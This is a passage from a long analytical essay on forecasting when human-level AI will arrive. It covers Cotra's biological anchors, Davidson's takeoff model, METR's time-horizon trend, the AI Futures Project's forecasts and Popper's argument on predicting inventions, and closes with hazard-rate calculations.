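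In the medium-horizon example, changing only this number to a threefold yearly gain moves the date from about 2045 to 2032, when the training run would cost about $13 billion. This assumes that the gains can continue that long, whereas Cotra capped them. Alexander missed how much depended on this number in his 2022 article because he changed several inputs at once. He made algorithms improve faster but made chips, economic growth and spending less favourable, so the changes partly cancelled out and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did notice the problem, and argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it treated algorithmic efficiency and chip prices as single values rather than ranges.

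Alexander concludes that a forecaster who had corrected this one number would have come very close to today's forecasts. That agreement is impressive for a model from 2020, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are right. Forecasters could all be wrong about how much compute is needed, and nobody will know until someone builds the system.

Another problem is Cotra's starting year. She counted algorithmic progress from 2020, so her estimate of the compute needed had to describe the methods of 2020. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that she based the efficiency of those methods on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, the estimate isn't specific to 2020, and counting progress from another year would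 move the forecast by decades.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added a feedback loop missing from Cotra's model, in which AI helps to improve AI. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of the work of improving algorithms and chips, which speeds up progress and raises effective compute further. Automation also makes the economy grow faster, so companies have more to spend on training. Davidson used Cotra's estimates of the compute needed, but also allowed for higher spending and more use of compute to run finished systems. His median for AGI was 2043, against 2053 for the version of Cotra's model he compared it with.

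The loop matters most near the end. Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times more effective compute, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. With his best-guess inputs, the transition would take about 12 years with human effort alone and about five with AI's help. When he allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median was about three years, with a 10th–90th percentile range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

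Davidson says that AGI arrives in his framework by improving and scaling current approaches, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". He allows for some invention, since "2020 algorithms" means whatever experts of that year could have devised after two to five years of experimenting with the extra compute. Beyond that, better software only reduces the compute needed. Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured growth rates and got 2030. If the model is right, current methods should produce AGI around the beginning of Sutskever's range.

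### What happens if compute slows

If compute drives progress, slower growth in compute should delay it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much it would delay growth in the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation organisation. That time horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025.

Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon, *Y*, depend on training compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, *A*:

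*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The second describes how algorithms improve, where *E* is the compute used for research experiments:

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When experimental compute grows exponentially, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that of *E*. If that ratio were 1, fourfold growth in experimental compute would bring fourfold growth in efficiency. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

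Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, they infer that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, *γ*. This gives their main result:

growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research compute

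The terms that multiply the growth rate of compute are all constants, so halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would then double every fourteen.

The result depends on the second equation, in which compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. But compute and algorithms could both improve steadily without one causing the other. As an invented example, suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. If compute growth slows to twofold and algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, the growth rate of the time horizon halves. If algorithmic progress comes from people's ideas and stays at threefold, the time horizon still grows at 72% of its old rate.

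Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the model is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. The fit was good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the lines flattened somewhat at the top. Part of the flattening may have come from training large models on too little data, since correcting for that improved the fit. The researchers don't consider the test decisive. It supports only the first equation and can't show whether better algorithms depend on compute, because the algorithms within each family were the same.

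The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

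Davidson's model assumes that AI systems doing research speed up progress in algorithms and chips. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI's research labour drives runaway progress without more chips, and they say their forecast holds only until one begins. If AI labour can substitute for compute for experiments, the seven-year delay is too long.

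### How fast compute is growing

Compute was still growing very quickly in late 2026. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the record for capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

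OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the total because they used only about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and keep growing fourfold a year while the total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they can't grow much faster than the total. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI makes the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

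Longer training runs are also approaching a limit. They account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects companies to reach that length around 2027.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for data centres and chips that Anthropic planned when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been rising about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

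If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises a thousandfold in a little over four years, while at twofold growth the same increase takes ten. If growth slows around 2030, someone who expects known methods to be enough for AGI should give it a relatively high chance of arriving in each of the next few years and a lower chance in each year after that. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, they should spread their remaining probability over many years.

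### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody can date human-level AI by estimating the compute it needs. He begins with an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for about 2010 by estimating the brain's computing power and extending the trend in computers until it reached that level. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, close to his forecast, but human-level AI didn't follow.

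Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, says the timing depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they would need at each level of knowledge. Only the available compute can be graphed reliably. The amount needed depends on the method, which nobody knows. He also doesn't accept the brain's computation as a minimum. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another, so a skilled designer might build an equally capable mind that needs much less calculation.

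Sutskever could accept nearly all of this, but Yudkowsky used it to argue for *earlier* dates than Cotra's. If current methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, he expected people to find better ones first. Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for the either/or form of this argument, but thinks that faster progress came from the existing approach and that the paradigm hasn't changed.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the last point. Developers found that models do better when they use more compute to think before answering, and the reply treats this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 took only about two and a half times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities also suggests that something changed.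 The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. One commenter on the reply defends Cotra, saying the gain was real but limited because long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person.

The change was bigger than expected from a steady yearly efficiency gain, and compute-based forecasters didn't predict its timing. But it sped up progress, so it's better evidence for Yudkowsky's early dates than for a long wait.

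Karnofsky, who was chief executive of Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her report, replied that the model was a way to set limits on plausible timelines and was never supposed to identify a date (*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, 2021). If a crude method would work with enough compute, the year when that compute becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and a better idea can only make that date earlier.

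That is a good answer to Yudkowsky but a weaker one to Sutskever, who doubts that the crude method would work at all. The evolution anchor relies least on modern training methods, since evolution did produce human minds. But it requires 10^41 FLOP, about 200 trillion times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings. That limit is too high to help choose between 2030 and 2045.

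Karnofsky also argued that even if AI needs breakthroughs, Cotra's forecast would be too early only if researchers couldn't achieve them in the coming decades, despite having plenty of money, talent and computing power. This was persuasive when the necessary compute was expected around 2050, which gave researchers thirty years to find them. It is less persuasive now that corrected growth rates put the date around 2030, about four years away.

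## Timelines extrapolated from benchmarks and research speed

A forecaster can measure what AI systems can already do and extend the trend, without estimating how much compute a milestone needs. The trend includes the effect of past ideas. Between 2019 and 2025 developers built larger models, trained them on people's judgements of their answers and then taught them to reason at length, and the gains all appear in the same curve. If researchers keep having useful ideas at about the same rate, the curve should continue, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what the next idea is. People forecast solar panel prices the same way, without knowing which manufacturing improvement will come next.

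Sutskever says the next step needs an idea nobody has had. A trend forecaster can reply that the same was true of many earlier steps. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo is unimpressed by claims about what current methods can't do, because the field has spent ten years overcoming one supposed limitation after another. He and his colleagues also think extending measured trends has a better record than intuition alone.

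They suggest a rule of thumb: expect a trend to last about as long as it already has. By that rule, a forecaster in late 2026 could extend a trend that began in 2019 until about 2033, which covers only the early part of Sutskever's range.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of these tasks. Some are as simple as looking up a fact, while others involve writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.

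To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success, *p*, falls as the human time, *t*, rises:

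log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

A more capable AI has a higher *α*, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. With *t* in minutes and the invented values *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task an AI can manage, though people often take it to mean how long the AI can work by itself. On tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed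 results on the rest.

The people METR timed were also new to each project. An eight-hour horizon therefore measures an AI against a new contractor's day of work on a well-specified task. An established employee who already knows the code and the people would often get much more done in that time.

### The doubling time and the latest figures

METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six models to go on. In January 2026 it revised the test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. That would mean the horizon grows nearly sevenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

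GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and corrected the figure in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable.

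By the time METR tested Opus 4.6, its test had too few long tasks. The tasks in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR could no longer say precisely how far ahead the best models were.

METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update found some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

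The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

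METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If so, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, and the true horizon has grown faster than METR's plot shows.

But equal steps on the plot don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth just after GPT-4 was relatively easy, which makes the later growth more impressive.

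A more worrying objection is that developers could train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours in the original plot, and that METR had published descriptions of tasks like them. A company could buy training data for similar tasks and lengthen its model's horizon without making the model more capable in general. A steady doubling time doesn't rule this out. Sutskever raises the same problem with his example of the student who practises for competitions.

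### What reasoning models did to the trend

The faster growth roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. It also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together from the pattern of results, so it can compare models that took different tests and add harder tests as models master the old ones. Unlike METR's hours, the index's points have no everyday meaning. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived as it did among models without reasoning.

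So the old trend didn't already account for this idea. Extending the seven-month doubling time for two years from September 2024 would have predicted about 11-fold growth in the horizon. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives 48-fold growth, which the old trend would have taken another 15 months to reach.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake in January 2026. Extending the 2019–2025 trend from Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too low, because the horizon had reached about 12 hours in under two months (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

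These errors weaken the claim that trends already include the effect of new ideas, but they don't refute it. Researchers kept finding ideas, and someone who predicted continued exponential growth was right about the general direction. But a forecaster can't assume that the next idea will keep the trend's slope the same. The idea discussed here made the slope steeper, and growth could slow if the next one takes a long time to arrive.

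Kokotajlo considered two explanations for the speed-up in December 2025. One was that the horizon's growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. This has to happen eventually if AI is to outperform people on tasks of every length. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before (invented numbers), the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. METR found that a steady exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a superexponential curve.

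Kokotajlo thought it more likely that companies had gained from a rapid, temporary expansion of reinforcement learning. He expected growth to start returning to its long-run average at about that time, once reinforcement learning used most of their training compute and they could no longer expand it so quickly. But the AI Futures Project reported in April that new models had stayed on the faster trend, and he shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months.

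Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier, with reinforcement learning as an example. If he is right, a good idea can make further improvements easier for years, an effect that a forecaster wouldn't see in the earlier trend. The rule of thumb also supports the faster slope less than the long-run trend. The faster slope began in about September 2024, so the rule supports extending it only until early 2029, before Sutskever's range begins.

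### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its forecasting model to simulate three possibilities that a straight line through METR's data leaves out: growth in compute may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and horizon doublings may get easier as the horizon grows. The model runs many times with different input values, some supported by data and the rest guessed by the project's researchers.

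In each simulation, the model first calculates when AI will automate coding. It then estimates how long faster coding, more compute and better research taste will take to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and then how far AI can improve itself. The original version set the compute needed for an Automated Coder (AC) by estimating the time horizon an AC would have and extending METR's trend to that horizon.

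The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the trend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing superexponential growth with a steady exponential, while keeping his other inputs unchanged, moved his forecast for AC back five years, to 2034. A steady exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months put AC in 2030.

He also didn't know whether an AC would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, or about ten doublings, which would take roughly three and a half years at four months per doubling and six years at seven. In April he cut his estimate of the horizon needed, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If growth is steady, even a large error in the horizon needed shifts the date by only a few years, as with compute. But the authors aren't sure that any finite horizon would be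 enough, and if none is, the calculation gives no date.

They list other weaknesses in METR's measure. Long tasks become so expensive to build and time that METR may have to stop measuring just when the trend matters most. An AI that improves only on short tasks can also end up with a *shorter* horizon, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it can then cross 50% at a shorter task length.

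Partly for these reasons, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched to coding uplift as their preferred measure. They find it easier to estimate how much an AC would speed up coding than the length of the tasks it could complete. The simple version of their calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help.

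Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling every five months and an AC at an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. The same formula shows how much each input matters:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait from August 2026 | AC arrives |
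|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4, the average in an April survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.04, the lowest figure from a METR study | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 months | September 2028 |

METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their uplift. The figure they reported in surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

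Lifland and colleagues adjusted that to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because other researchers thought uplift was growing more slowly. So even this simple trend depends heavily on one company's opinion surveys and one forecaster's judgement.

The full model can also use AI companies' revenue, and in August forecasts based on uplift, revenue and the time horizon gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three forecasts, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

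### Forecasts from December 2025 to November 2026

The group's forecasts moved earlier at every update. The table gives medians, with 10–90 ranges in brackets where the updates state them.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: mid-2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030). Lifland: January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070). Halstead: January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
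| November 2026 | SAR | All the authors: probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Lifland, a main contributor to the trend-based forecasts, gave a range in August that was more than 43 years wide. He had lengthened the model's forecast to allow for unnoticed mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He therefore took seriously the possibility that the trends would fail for decades.

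The November forecast followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the group's forecasters expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development.

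Several simple extrapolations gave dates for SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. In the full model, the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 had a median SAR date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because the speed-up then had to be growing more slowly.

The filter discarded almost all the simulations, since even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. Those that remained combined inputs in ways the forecasters had thought unlikely three months earlier. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if total progress had sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the filter kept the wrong simulations.

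In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. He warns that when progress is exponential, small differences in acceleration can change the date substantially.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says that extra compute for experiments may explain much of Anthropic's speed-up. He adds that if AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back from OpenAI's best AI to the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3. The total uplift compared with having no AI should be higher.

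Tadepalli's other objection, which METR's evidence doesn't address, is that faster AI research might produce SAR without producing TED-AI soon afterwards. AI may need data from other kinds of work, and collecting it could take years.

### How well the forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI automating coding and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

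The overall figure combines predictions that varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors graded their own predictions, and the overall figure also depends on how they combined the scores. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February.

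A pace of 65% isn't a large error in the date so far. It would spread the events predicted for 2027 from late 2027 to mid-2029. Few forecasters who expected AI to need several more decades made predictions specific enough to grade this way.

The forecasting models' estimates have been less steady. The version behind *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than AC. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 version put full coding automation about three to five years later. Corrections to the model accounted for more of that change than new evidence did. The earlier version had ignored that improvements get harder to find, and it had a bug in how it modeled AI's help with research.

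During 2026 the forecasts reversed most of their earlier change. If the speed-up that the group inferred in November is real, the corrected model was now underestimating the pace of progress, and the group couldn't say with confidence why. In January it had written in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it couldn't confidently predict a specific year.

The AI Futures Project discussed a survey of forecasts for 2025 in which predictions of benchmark scores were about right overall. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so short-term accuracy doesn't show whose timeline is right. People can agree about next year's test results and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to human-level AI.

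### What the trends don't measure

Most of METR's tasks have a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. In its November update, METR also tested judgement, which is harder to train with reinforcement learning because success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction depends on such judgement, so a forecast of SAR needs evidence about judgement as well as coding.

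Extrapolated horizons also look high compared with AI's performance on companies' own research. At 80% success, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the extrapolated horizons at 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's. METR would expect some gap, since it has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and that horizons vary widely between fields.

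If the gap stayed constant, real work would follow the same trend about 20 months later, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. But Naam finds that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months at one company is too short to establish a trend. If the gap keeps widening, though, an AC will arrive later than METR's trend suggests, and the uplift trend will be a better guide if companies can measure it properly.

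None of these measures shows how much experience an AI needs to learn something new. A company can lengthen its model's time horizon by training it on more tasks, even if the model still needs far more examples than a person. Inefficient use of data is one of the few limitations Kokotajlo takes seriously, and he would like to see how AI systems compare with people in how quickly they improve as they spend more time on a task. The trends are therefore much better evidence of when an Automated Coder might arrive than of when Sutskever's human-like learner might.

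## Whether the arrival of an unknown idea can be forecast

A forecast of when Sutskever's human-like learner will arrive can't be based on a trend, because nobody can plot progress towards an idea that nobody has had. A well-known argument in philosophy implies that such a forecast can't have any basis, because predicting an idea means already having it. If the argument is sound, "5 to 20 years" doesn't count as a forecast.

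### Popper and MacIntyre on predicting inventions

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that Marxism and other theories that claimed to have found the laws of history were attempting something impossible. A blog post on the book, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his reasoning.

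Popper found the claim that we can't predict the growth of knowledge convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He accepted that this wasn't a proof but said he had one elsewhere, which he eventually published in *The Open Universe* (1982). There he argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

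The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took up the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), with an example he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the description has just done so. The argument has these premises:

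1. To predict an invention, a forecaster must say what the invention is.
2. If the invention is a radically new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it.
3. Once somebody has invented it, it no longer lies in the future.

It follows that nobody can predict a radically new invention. MacIntyre says "radically" because people could predict flying machines just by combining what they already knew about birds and machines. He also means predictions with rational grounds, so a novelist's lucky guess doesn't refute him.

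Sutskever's missing idea may not be radical in this sense. The transformer was more like the flying machine, since it combined attention, feed-forward layers and other parts that researchers already used. If the missing idea is also a recombination, premise 2 doesn't apply to it.

*Popper and the Course of History*, an opinion article in Mises Wire, which is published by a free-market institute, makes a more basic objection to Popper. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now. It follows that nobody knows any of it now, but the definition can't show how much of it there will be. The article compares Popper to a professor who warns a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know answers they don't know. The warning is true but gives the students no information about the exam. The article still expects many discoveries that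 nobody anticipated, and denies only that logic alone can establish this.

For timelines, though, the first premise is the weak one. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way for two people to move a load that then took ten people. The forecaster would be predicting what the invention would do, but not how it would work. Sutskever likewise describes his milestone as a machine that learns as well as a person. The Mises Wire article mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who foresaw television without knowing how to build one. Popper said that his argument didn't rule out every kind of social prediction.

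MacIntyre himself supplies the basis for a reply. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a university's teaching outline of his book, lists statistical regularities among the things he considers predictable. One of his examples is that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem raises the chance of an early solution. If so, the timing of a discovery can have a probability, whatever the discovery turns out to be.

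Engineers who know how a machine will work can list the remaining steps and estimate how long each will take. Nobody can do this for an idea they don't have. Sutskever's "5 to 20 years" could therefore be a development schedule only if he already has the idea. If he doesn't, he needs an estimate of how often such ideas arrive.

### What a rate of arrival gives

A forecaster can assign an idea a hazard rate, which is its chance per year of arriving, without knowing its content, just as an insurer can price fire cover without knowing which houses will burn. The calculations that follow are illustrations with invented inputs.

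Suppose one idea is missing, the hazard rate never changes, and the average wait is 10 years. The chance that the idea is still missing after *t* years is then

*e*^(−*t*/10).

If an idea has a constant hazard rate and an average wait of 10 years, the chance that it has not yet arrived falls to 90% after 1.1 years and to 10% after 23 years. The upper end of this 10–90% range is about 22 times the lower end. This ratio is the same for every constant hazard rate, since doubling the average wait doubles both ends.

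The top of Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years is only 4 times the bottom. For the middle half of the distribution above, from 2.9 to 13.9 years, the ratio is 4.8. No constant hazard rate would give the idea more than a 47% chance of arriving between 5 and 20 years from now. If he meant his range to cover most of the probability, it doesn't fit a single idea that could come at any moment.

Several missing ideas would fit better. Suppose researchers have to find them one after another, each taking 2.9 years on average. The waits add up, and an unusually long wait for one idea tends to offset a short wait for another:

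| Ideas missing | Average total wait | 10–90 range | Ratio of far end to near end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 years | 0.3 to 6.7 years | 22 |
| 2 | 5.8 years | 1.5 to 11 years | 7.3 |
| 4 | 11.6 years | 5 to 19 years | 3.8 |
| 10 | 29 years | 18 to 41 years | 2.3 |

Assuming four missing ideas gives almost exactly Sutskever's range. As the number of missing ideas rises, the date gets later, and the range gets wider in years but narrower relative to the wait. The order of discovery matters little. If four teams look for the four ideas at the same time and each idea takes 6 years on average, the range is about 5 to 22 years.

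His range is also consistent with needing one idea, if building the system afterwards takes a known amount of time. If finding the idea takes seven years on average, and it then takes a fixed four years to scale it up and for the learner to surpass people, the 10–90 range is about 5 to 20 years. Most of the precision comes from the four fixed years, which set a minimum. The 10–90 range for the search alone is still about nine months to 16 years.

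Sutskever's range could be reasonable, but only on assumptions he didn't state. He spoke of a missing principle, in the singular, which suggests he was assuming one idea and a few years of building. Benson-Tilsen's view that a strong mind needs a collection of ideas is closer to the bottom row of the table.

These calculations also assume that the forecaster knows how many ideas are missing. If nobody knows the number, needing many ideas no longer makes the timeline more predictable. Suppose the number is equally likely to be one or ten, at 2.9 years each. The 10–90 range then runs from about eight months to 36 years, a ratio of 56.

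### Updating when nothing happens

A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate learns nothing from the idea's failure to arrive. If the average wait is 10 years today and the idea still hasn't arrived in 2036, the average wait will still be 10 years. This is right for a radioactive atom, whose rate of decay physicists know. But a forecaster who has only guessed the rate should lower it after a decade without success, because the delay is evidence that the guess was too high.

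Suppose the forecaster thinks any hazard rate is possible, considers low rates more likely than high ones, and has an average estimate of 10% a year. With a standard choice of distribution (an exponential one), the estimate after *t* years without success is

1 ÷ (10 + *t*).

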